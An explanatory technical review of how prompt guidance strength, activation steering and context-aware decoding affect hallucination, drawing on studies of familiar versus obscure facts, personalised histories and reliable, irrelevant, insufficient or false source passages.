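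The exceptions were the more dangerous traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When Izawa and colleagues amplified these in Llama, steering the whole state just after the attention layer worked best. For hallucination, it scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the three heads. Steering the whole state also sometimes did less harm to MMLU and IFEval scores when they amplified these traits. They suggest that harmful responses involve more than style and use parts of the model that also handle facts and instructions.

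The benefits are therefore clearest for coherence and for traits such as humour. Izawa and colleagues did not count false statements in the humorous answers. The heads may also be harder to isolate in larger models, since similar heads appeared in several layers instead of one in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B.

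## Are errors under guidance worse where the model knows less?

Errors under guidance are probably worse where the model knows less, although none of the studies discussed here tests this directly by raising λ on both facts the model knows well and facts it knows badly. There are two accounts of why an amplified context leads to false statements. On the knowledge-gap account, guidance exposes gaps in the model's knowledge, because the context easily overrides weak stored knowledge. On the interference account, the context also overrides facts that the model would otherwise state correctly. The accounts are compatible, and each has some evidence. Models make many more errors about unfamiliar things even before a context is added, but adding one can cause errors about well-known facts too.

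### One formula for both accounts

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a true one and a false one that suits the context. The odds of the false answer are its probability divided by that of the true answer. Let r be the factor by which the context multiplies these odds under ordinary prompting. The logarithm of the odds is simply the difference between the two answers' logits, so the guidance rule gives:

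log-odds of the false answer = log-odds without context + (1 + λ) · log r

Starting from λ = −1, each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds by r, as in the comedy example.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The context favours the false answer by a factor of r = 4 for both facts, and each entry is the probability of the false answer.

| Fact | No context (λ = −1) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
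|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 91% |
| Poorly known | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | over 99% |

For the poorly known fact, the odds without context are 20 to 80, or 0.25. They rise to 1 at λ = 0, 4 at λ = 1 and 16 at λ = 2, which are probabilities of 50%, 80% and 94%.

Here, stored knowledge delays errors as guidance gets stronger. The false answer becomes as likely as the true one at λ = 0 for the poorly known fact, but only at about λ = 2.3 for the well-known one. By λ = 4, the model gets both facts wrong most of the time.

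The example assumes that r is the same for both facts. Under the interference account, r might be much larger for a familiar fact, for instance because the context mentions something closely related. If r were 10 for the well-known fact and 2 for the poorly known one, both error rates would be about 50% at λ = 1. At λ = 2, the error rate would be higher for the well-known fact, at 91% against 67%. So whether errors are worse where the model knows less depends on how likely the false answer is without the context, and on whether r is larger for familiar or unfamiliar facts. There is much more evidence about the first factor.

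### Why models guess about rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it can know the date only from its training data.

Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from ordinary training, even when the training data contain no mistakes. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to false ones,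 which is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The second measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. If a birthday is missing from the data, the classifier can do little better than chance, so the model will nearly always be wrong if it names a date.

A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know instead. But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them reward guessing.

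Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), long answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 had factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones.

But a model can also state fewer facts where it knows less, rather than make more errors. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that it produces. From the most to the least popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but its precision only fell from 0.79 to 0.76. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell more, from 0.63 for popular entities to 0.51 for obscure ones. The knowledge-gap account should therefore apply less to models that state fewer facts where they know less, unless amplifying the context also weakens this tendency.

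A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer even where its knowledge is weak. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. For obscure facts, the true answer had a median rank of 42 among possible next tokens in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen-8B. About a third of the true answers in Mistral-7B were outside the top 100. For common facts, fewer than 8.3% ranked that low.

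Where the model knows little, guidance has few correct answers to displace. A context that changes the answer will usually replace one mistake with another, leaving the error rate the same. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B was right about only 5% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but about 52% of those with the most. Guidance could therefore lower accuracy on the obscure subjects by at most 5 percentage points. This may be why amplifying the prompt reduced accuracy on TriviaQA for the LLaMA models but not for the GPT-2 models, whose accuracy was already low.

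So the total number of errors can be highest for obscure facts even if guidance adds more errors elsewhere. A model that knows more about a subject also has more material for a plausible wrong answer. The same work found that errors based on something the model had learned about the subject rose from 1% of answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

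Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active for one group but not the other.

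The same features distinguished known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity. The "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues found these features in models before chat training, but the features also affected whether the chat versions refused to answer.

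When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously refused to discuss. On average, though, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced them much more.

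These signals also affect recall. The attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more to names the model knows. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, while strengthening the "known" feature increased it. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering was also very strong, at about twice the length of the hidden state.

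These results suggest how an amplified context could cause errors on either account. A persona that never admits ignorance might push the model to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. A context that made a familiar name look unfamiliar might suppress facts the model knows. Both are conjectures, because Ferrando and colleagues changed the features directly and didn't test whether guidance changes them.

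### Unfamiliar entities are easier to sway

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the knowledge-gap account more directly, though only with ordinary prompting. For example, if a prompt says that Harry hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly they are, what a model has learned about the books can conflict with the prompt. If the names are Susie and Alia instead, the model has only the prompt to rely on.

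Du and colleagues covered 122 topics, such as capital cities and official languages. For each topic, they collected 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, and wrote 600 short contexts like "The capital of {entity} is {answer}". They measured how much each context shifted the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. An entity's susceptibility is the average shift across all the contexts.

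In Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics with open-ended questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference. Du and colleagues also counted how often each entity appeared near its correct answer in the training data. This count had a correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility, so more familiar entities tended to be less susceptible, but familiarity left most of the variation unexplained. Very familiar entities were seldom easy to sway, but some rare ones were hard to sway too.

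This supports the knowledge-gap account but doesn't show that r is larger for unfamiliar entities. In the invented example above, r = 4 for both facts, but the divergence between λ = −1 and λ = 0 is about nine times larger for the poorly known fact because its answer was less certain to start with. Du and colleagues' results could come entirely from such differences in starting odds.

In a related test, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates to answer questions about scientists. The models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if fame alone misled them. For one GPT model, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Its error rate also fell from 10.9% to 5.1% when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. Familiarity seems to help a model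 reject a wrong answer as well as recall the right one.

### When a user's history spoils a known fact

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-developed case for the interference account. It defines a personalisation-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly without the user's history. Because the model must know the answer, ignorance can't explain these errors, but counting them also can't show whether personalisation would cause more or fewer errors on facts the model doesn't know.

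Sun and colleagues study ordinary personalisation, in which a system puts a user's past chats, or a summary of them, into the prompt. They do not vary λ. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users. Half need the user's history, and half are factual questions that the history can't answer. Sun and colleagues searched for factual questions similar in meaning to each user's past conversations, so a user who had often discussed a subject would get a question close to it. In the terms used above, they looked for questions on which r was likely to be large.

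They kept half of the benchmark for testing. A system that retrieved relevant chats answered 8.8% of the factual test questions correctly with Llama-3.1-8B and 30% with Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy fell in all three models they tested as they put more of the history into the prompt. This is the closest they come to varying the strength of the context, but a longer history adds new material, while a higher λ amplifies what is already there.

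The models probably fabricated less than such low scores suggest. The prompts told them to answer based on the chat history or its summary, even when the question had nothing to do with either. A model could obey by replying that the history doesn't contain the answer. The judge, another language model, only had to decide whether the response contained the correct answer, so it would have marked this honest reply as wrong.

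Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to entanglement, in which the internal directions for personal information and for facts overlap, so adding a history also disturbs recall. To test this, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's final hidden states with and without the history, averaged over each response. The states differed more when the personalised answer was wrong than when it was right. This result was highly significant, but it is weak evidence for entanglement. A wrong answer contains different words from the correct one, so its hidden states would differ more whatever caused the mistake.

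They also simulated the effect on people who learn from a personalised chatbot. Two small Llama models played students, and four larger models played teachers. The researchers chose 100 questions that a student couldn't answer alone, let the student question the teacher until it indicated that it understood, and then tested it. Students with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than those with standard teachers.

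Here too, the instructions may explain part of the result. The standard teacher had to be factual, answer in detail and explain each step to a beginner, while the personalised teacher had to answer concisely from the chat history. The first set of instructions would probably produce better teaching even if no personal information were involved. Nobody has shown that a small language model learns from a conversation the way a person does.

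### Removing the history's influence restores the facts

Sun and colleagues' remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), works inside the model. It first finds the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer. A simple classifier then reads the hidden state at that layer and estimates whether the history is harming a factual answer. There are three versions of the next step:

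- FPPS-H subtracts the whole change that the history made to the hidden state if the estimated risk is above a threshold.
- FPPS-S always adds a multiple of a steering vector, which pushes towards factual answers when the risk is high and towards personal ones when it is low.
- FPPS-M uses the steering vector at low risk and removes the history's effect at high risk.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to personal and factual questions, for two ways of supplying the history.

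| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieved chats: personal | factual | Llama-3.1-8B, profile summary: personal | factual | Qwen2.5-14B, retrieved chats: personal | factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.6 | 8.8 | 47.2 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| FPPS-H | 25.6 | 80.8 | 37.6 | 80.8 | 34.0 | 80.8 |
| FPPS-S | 36.0 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| FPPS-M | 34.8 | 80.4 | 46.4 | 75.2 | 36.0 | 80.0 |

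FPPS-M raised accuracy on factual questions to between 75% and 81% in these three settings and lowered accuracy on personal questions by at most about 3 points. It also recovered an average of 7.0% in the experiment with simulated students. In another setting, where Qwen2.5-14B received a summary that the system updated step by step, factual accuracy reached only 58%.

The large recovery is good evidence for the interference account. FPPS supplies no new facts, so most of the answers must already have been in the model. But nearly all the benefit comes from removing the history's effect, which is similar to setting λ to −1 for those questions. Gentle steering towards factual answers helped much less.

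The classifier's task may also have been easy. Sun and colleagues trained it on factual questions where the history had made the answers worse and personal questions where it had made them better. The classifier could therefore do well just by detecting whether a question was about the user. If so, a system that left out the history for impersonal questions might work about as well, without any steering.

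### Separating ignorance from lost knowledge

Sun and colleagues look only at facts the model knows. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compare errors about known and unknown facts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question six times. Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Never more than 6% of the questions fell in between. The models knew roughly two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and one third of the Natural Questions answers.

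The researchers then put new text before the questions. Some prompts were written in the voice of a hesitant person, some included a request for truthful answers, and some resembled everyday requests. One described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. With these prompts, the models got between 4% and 6% of known TriviaQA answers wrong, and between 7% and 14% of known Natural Questions answers.

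Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompts, but chose the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The instruction may not be the only cause, since the new prompts contained one worked example and the original ones had three. Even without amplification, changing the text around a question made the models get some answers wrong that they had previously gotten right.

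Which known facts the models got wrong depended heavily on the model and the prompt. On facts that two models both knew, their errors overlapped little. Within the same model, two kinds of prompt shared between 29% and 47% of their errors. This suggests that r varies widely across combinations of context and fact, and that a model can know a fact well and still get it wrong under a particular wording.

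High certainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

Simhi and colleagues used activation steering to check that the two groups of errors really differed. They computed a vector pointing from the hidden states behind wrong answers to those behind right ones, and added it at the 48 attention heads that best separated the two. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the difference supports their classification and the idea that interference is separate from ignorance. Still, most of the errors on known facts remained, so steering can't always easily recover a fact that the model knows.

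Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got a much more negative result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether an answer will be wrong. They then steered each model at six strengths along the direction that separated right from wrong answers. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any errors.

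The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Simhi and colleagues changed 48 attention heads, while Roy and colleagues added a vector at one layer and one position, just before the answer began. Roy and colleagues also pooled errors about known and unknown facts. Four of their models answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, so most of those models' mistakes were probably due to a lack of knowledge.

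But ignorance can't easily explain a correction rate of exactly zero, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 64% of the questions correctly. Some of its wrong answers should have been close enough that even a random disturbance would correct them. The steering may have been too weak to change any answers, and the correction rate can't show whether any changed. Roy and colleagues say that either the direction doesn't cause errors or their steering method was badly calibrated. Their result is a good reason not to rely on this kind of steering to fix errors, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the answers.

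### Strength and difficulty in the same experiment

None of these studies varies λ and familiarity together. The closest is an activation steering experiment in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They used NQ-Swap, a benchmark that creates knowledge conflicts by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a false one. They built a vector from the difference between the hidden states for a question alone and for the same question with a conflicting passage. Adding the vector pushes the model towards its stored knowledge, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage. A model that repeats the passage's answer is faithful to its source but factually wrong.

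Lou and colleagues split the results for Llama-3.1-8B by question difficulty, which is at best a rough proxy for the model's familiarity with the topic. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer from the passage and how often it gave the true answer from its stored knowledge.

| Difficulty | False answer, no steering | Steered towards passage | True answer, no steering | Steered towards stored knowledge |
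|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.8% | 56.2% | 42.6% | 62.4% |
| Medium | 49.6% | 57.3% | 33.1% | 56.1% |
| Hard | 64.2% | 74.3% | 12.4% | 49.8% |

The model followed the false passage more often on hard questions, both before and after steering, as the knowledge-gap account predicts. But steering towards the passage raised the share of false answers by about the same amount for easy and hard questions (10.4 and 10.1 percentage points). It multiplied the odds of a false answer by about 1.5 for easy, 1.4 for medium and 1.6 for hard questions. This is roughly what the two-answer formula would give if strengthening the context had a similar effect on all three groups. The comparison is loose because the figures are shares of many questions, while the formula describes the probability of one answer.

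Steering the other way had a larger effect on hard questions, raising the share of true answers from 12.4% to 49.8%. The model evidently had many of these answers stored, and the false passage had been suppressing them. Hard questions may therefore often be ones whose answers the model knows too weakly to give when the context contradicts them, which fits both accounts.

Lou and colleagues also tested how steering affected the recall of known facts when no passage contradicted them. On four sets of questions that Llama had answered perfectly, steering towards the context lowered accuracy to 85.5–91.7%, and steering towards stored knowledge lowered it to 80.8–98%. Since both directions lowered accuracy, some of the loss must come from disturbing the model rather than from the context.

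The balance between the two sources shifted smoothly as the study varied steering strength. But the curves for this combine questions of all difficulties, while the split by difficulty compares no steering with only one strength in each direction. So the results can't show whether answers about well-known facts stay correct up to a higher strength before becoming wrong, as the formula predicts. To find out, researchers could sort facts by questioning the model repeatedly, as Simhi and colleagues did, and then raise λ in steps with the same context for each group. They would need to count newly wrong answers separately from those that were already wrong without guidance, or obscure facts would look worse regardless of guidance's effect on them.

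## Does reliable source text in the context reduce fabrication?

Reliable source text usually reduces fabrication, but how much it helps depends on what guidance amplifies. If guidance amplifies the source text, increasing its strength makes the model follow the text more closely, up to a point. If guidance amplifies a persona instead, the source text should lower the error rate at every strength, but errors can still grow as λ rises. In both cases, the text has to be relevant, correct and complete enough to answer the question.

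### Amplifying the document itself

When the amplified context is a document that contains the answer, guidance mostly raises the probability of words that the document states or supports. The document usually doesn't make an invented detail more likely, so raising λ lowers that detail's probability.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding by having eight models summarise news articles, leaving the article out of the baseline pass. At λ = 0.5, all eight wrote summaries that agreed better with the articles according to FactKB, an automatic consistency score. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN-DM, a set of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, a set of BBC articles.

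One of the articles reported the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model called him Pat Lally, linked him to Westminster and gave his age as 82, although he was 64. With guidance, the model wrote that Lally, known for the series *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, had died in hospital on Tuesday. The article supports all of these details.

Shi and colleagues also tested question answering at λ = 1, using Natural Questions with the original documents and NQ-Swap, whose documents contain planted false answers. The table shows the percentage of model answers that exactly matched the answer in the document.

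| Model | Original documents, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | False documents, λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 29.4 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters | 81.8 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

LLaMA-30B's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap is a gain only in faithfulness to the context, since each additional match is a false statement about the world. Results on the original documents are better evidence about truth, and the gains were smaller. The six models outside the FLAN-T5 family improved by 3 to 11 points. Some of this improvement may reflect a change in format, since exact-match scoring penalises a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

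The two FLAN-T5 models got slightly worse on the original documents. Shi and colleagues point out that these models had already trained on Natural Questions. A simpler explanation is that they already found the answer more than 80% of the time, so there were fewer wrong answers for amplification to correct than right ones for it to spoil.

The best strength also depended on whether the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Shi and colleagues varied the strength on three datasets, and λ = 0.5 improved results on all of them. Higher values improved results further only on tasks with such a contradiction.

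### Smaller benefits for newer models

Recent models are better than older ones at using a document without context-aware decoding. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) retested the method on six models, including four from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored most answers by word overlap with the expected answer. At λ = 1, the average score rose from 60.3 to 68.1 on passages with planted false answers but fell from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. At λ = 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

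The small loss at λ = 1 is the net result of a larger number of changed answers. On ordinary passages, guidance made 7.1% of the models' correct answers wrong and corrected some of their wrong ones.

In *Accept or Repair*, a paper from the previous month, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced where the loss came from. They split ordinarily sampled answers by whether they appeared in the passage, then measured the effect of context-aware decoding on each group. On ordinary passages, it gained 1.3 points from answers that were not in the passage and lost 3.4 points from those that were. On false passages, it gained 8.0 points from the first group and lost only 0.2 from the second.

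The losses were larger where the model was very likely to give the same answer without the passage. A passage that confirms such an answer can raise its probability only slightly, so a less likely token that the passage happens to make more probable can overtake it under guidance. In one printed example, a model correctly answered "111" with ordinary sampling, and guidance changed the answer to "two".

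This may also be why the LLaMA models did worse on BoolQ when Sanchez and colleagues amplified the whole prompt, including the passage. Amplifying a document is most useful when the model would otherwise ignore it, and can do harm when the document and the model already agree. Several newer methods, including one in *When Context Misleads* (2026), try to avoid this trade-off between faithfulness and factuality.

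### Steering towards the document

Activation steering can also make a model rely more on a document. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram et al., 2026) builds a steering vector from about 1,500 NQ-Swap questions. For each question, it takes the model's hidden state for a prompt containing an instruction to use the passage, the passage and the question, then subtracts the hidden state for the question alone. The steering vector is the average of these differences. A multiplier, which is not on the same scale as λ, sets how much of the vector to add.

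ConFiQA is a benchmark whose passages contain planted false facts. With the method's multiplier set to 2, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer to 70.9% of the single-step questions, up from 35.3%. The share for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 47.3% to 65.9%.

Rewording the prompt did almost as well as steering on these questions. Anand and colleagues attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", which alone brought Llama-3.1-8B to 70.4%. This wording also helps when a passage might be false, because the model can report what Bob thinks without asserting it. On the two question sets that needed several steps of reasoning, though, rewording reached only 37% and 30%, while steering reached 54% and 53%.

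Anand and colleagues also varied the multiplier for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row shows the share of answers with marked repetition.

| Multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage's answer | 36.1% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 24.3% |
| Answer from stored knowledge | 30.4% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Repetitive text | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 52.9% |

Faithfulness peaks at a guidance strength of 2 and then falls sharply. At higher strengths, answers from the model's stored knowledge also keep getting rarer. The model increasingly gives neither the passage's answer nor its stored one because the text breaks down. When the passage named Brian Niccol as the head of Starbucks, for example, the model answered correctly at strengths 1 and 2 but wrote only "Brian Nic" at 3. So too much strength ruins the answer even when the amplified context is a short, correct document.

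### Amplifying a persona while the document is present

In all of these experiments, the document is part of what the method amplifies. An application that amplifies a persona or a user description would more naturally put the document in both passes, so that the difference between them reflects only the persona or description. The document would then affect the answer through the model's ordinary predictions, and guidance would give it no extra weight.

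In the two-answer example, the wrong answer for the poorly known fact had a probability of 20% without the persona, and the persona multiplied its odds by 4. Suppose a reliable document lowers the 20% to 1%, and the persona still multiplies the odds by 4. The odds without the persona are now 1 to 99, or about 0.01. At λ = 2, the persona multiplies them by 4 three times, which gives odds of about 0.65, or a probability of 39%, compared with 94% without the document.

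| Prompt | Amplified part | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | persona | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | over 99% |
| Persona and document | persona | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 91% |
| Persona and document | both | 20% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The document divides the odds of the wrong answer by about 25, which has the same effect as lowering λ by 2.3. That factor stays fixed as λ rises, while the persona keeps multiplying the odds of the wrong answer. At λ = 4, the model is wrong 91% of the time even with the correct answer in its context.

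In the last row, the baseline pass leaves out both the persona and the document. The persona and document together multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 4/25, or about 0.16, so each increase in λ makes the error rarer. This works only because the document has a stronger effect than the persona. If the document had only halved the odds, the two together would have doubled them, and raising λ would have made the error more common.

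All of these numbers are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that the persona's effect stays the same when a document is present. If the document is clear, the persona might change the tone but have little influence over facts, and the error rate would then rise more slowly than in the second row. A persona that distrusts official sources might make it rise faster.

No published experiment seems to have raised λ on a persona while keeping a source document in both passes, then counted the false statements. Sun and colleagues combined factual questions with users' histories, but the questions tested what the model could recall, not whether it could use a document. Two other experiments come closer to the missing test.

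In the first, Lee, Park and Lim kept the passage in both passes and amplified only an instruction. The main prompt told the model to answer using the passage, while the baseline prompt told it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. At λ = 2, the average score rose by 5.8 points on false passages and did not change on ordinary ones. So amplifying something other than the passage doesn't necessarily make a model less faithful to the passage.

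But this instruction directed the model towards the passage, which a persona usually doesn't do. Its effect was also weak. For the median of the six models, replacing the passage with an unrelated one reduced the log-probability of the model's own words 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. A context with a small effect can tolerate a large λ, but personas such as a toddler or a pirate change far more of the words in an answer.

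Lee, Park and Lim also amplified both parts at once with separate strengths, λ = 1 for the instruction and λ = 0.5 for the passage. This gained 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and spoiled about half as many correct answers as context-aware decoding did.

The second experiment, on the Bias Benchmark for QA, was less encouraging. He et al. kept each scene in both passes, but amplifying a statement about equal treatment lowered accuracy even when the scene gave the answer. The answers were multiple-choice, so the experiment can't measure how many details a strongly amplified persona would invent in a longer answer.

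### Irrelevant text

Applications often get their source text from a search system, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Searches also return irrelevant passages, and amplification applies both to passages that answer the question and to those that only mention similar things.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured this with activation steering. They built vectors that pushed four models towards the answer in a passage and away from their stored answer. They then tested each model with an "updated" passage, a distractor passage, and no passage. For example, one question asked who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer was Arkansas, but the updated passage named Duke, and the distractor named Kentucky as the 1996 winner.

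The table shows results for the simplest of their five methods, which adds the average difference between the two kinds of hidden state. The first two columns show how many answers match the updated passage, and the others show how many match the original answer.

| Model | Updated passage, no steering | Steered | Distractor, no steering | Steered | No passage, no steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
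| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 52% | 46% | 25% | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55% | 80% | 25% | 4% | 42% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 62% | 22% | 4% | 32% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% | 69% | 14% | 1% | 18% | 20% |

Steering made all four models better at following updated passages but much worse when given distractors. Accuracy without a passage hardly changed, so the models still had the facts. A test with only updated passages and prompts without a passage would have made the method look safe. The other four steering methods showed the same pattern.

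Distractors did harm even without steering. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 42% of the questions correctly with no passage and 25% with an irrelevant one.

The scores may overstate how often the steered models took a wrong answer from the distractor. Goyal and Daumé counted only exact matches with the original answer, so a model that replied that the passage didn't cover the question would have been marked wrong. The training data probably also contributed to the errors, because they included questions with an updated passage and questions with no passage, but none that required the model to recognize an irrelevant passage.

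Guidance could plausibly fail in the same way. A passage about Kentucky's victory in 1996 makes "Kentucky" more probable even when the question is about 1994, so a high λ could favour that name over a correct answer from the model's stored knowledge.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for controlling how much a model uses its context. It tested 11 models with relevant, false and irrelevant passages, and no method did well on all three. It included two methods related to context-aware decoding, COIECD and ACD, but not context-aware decoding itself. COIECD aims to make models follow conflicting passages, and ACD aims to protect them from irrelevant ones.

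With the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions, COIECD raised the share of false passages that the model followed, from 59.9% to 61.6%. It also made the model keep its own answer less often when a passage was irrelevant, down from 43.8% to 36.8%. With ACD, the model followed fewer of the false passages (55.2%) and kept its own answer more often when a passage was irrelevant (57.4%). Hagström and colleagues suspect that up to 14% of the irrelevant passages contained the correct answer, so keeping its own answer may not always have been right.

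Having a model first judge whether a passage was relevant worked better against irrelevant text than either method. With this check, GPT-4.1 kept its own answer 76.0% of the time, up from 52.2%. Its accuracy on these questions rose only from 53.9% to 56.7%, because its own answers were often wrong too.

### Relevant text that lacks the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

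Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each text was sufficient to answer the question paired with it. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test examples. By this measure, more than half of the questions in MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, came with insufficient text.

Retrieved text improved accuracy overall but made models less likely to decline to answer when they lacked the answer. The table shows how often three models from 2024 declined.

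| Model | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of these additional answers were correct, and answering more often is one purpose of retrieval. But *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and to 66.1% when the text was insufficient. The second figure may cover harder questions, but a gap this large suggests that having even insufficient text made the model more willing to guess. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence.

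However, the models in the main study answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Often they could answer without the text, or the text supplied one of two facts they needed. A rule that blocks every answer based on insufficient text would therefore remove many correct ones. Even with sufficient text, models sometimes failed to combine facts from different parts of it, and when they failed they invented an answer more often than they declined to give one.

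None of these experiments used guidance, but two others suggest how amplification might affect a model's responses when the text is insufficient. Lee, Park and Lim gave models passages that didn't contain the answer and instructed them to reply "unknown" in such cases. Amplifying the instruction and the passage raised the share of these replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. The share rose in all six models, but they still offered an answer half the time.

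In an example from Anand and colleagues, moderate steering replaced a partly wrong answer with an honest one, but slightly stronger steering led to fabrication. Llama-3.1-8B received a passage about the first Harry Potter book and a question about a prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, it answered at length from stored knowledge and wrongly placed the prophecy's first appearance in the fourth book. With a multiplier of 1 or 2, it replied that the text did not mention a prophecy. At 3, it claimed that the book did contain a prophecy, about a boy born from his "mother's mother's mother's", and then degenerated into endless repetition.

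### False text

A text can be sufficient but wrong, so checking that it is sufficient can't replace checking that it is correct. Rashtchian and Juan illustrate sufficiency with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that names the physics laboratory CERN is sufficient. The story about the room is a popular myth, so the sufficient passage is false, but it still meets the definition, which requires only that a text support a plausible answer.

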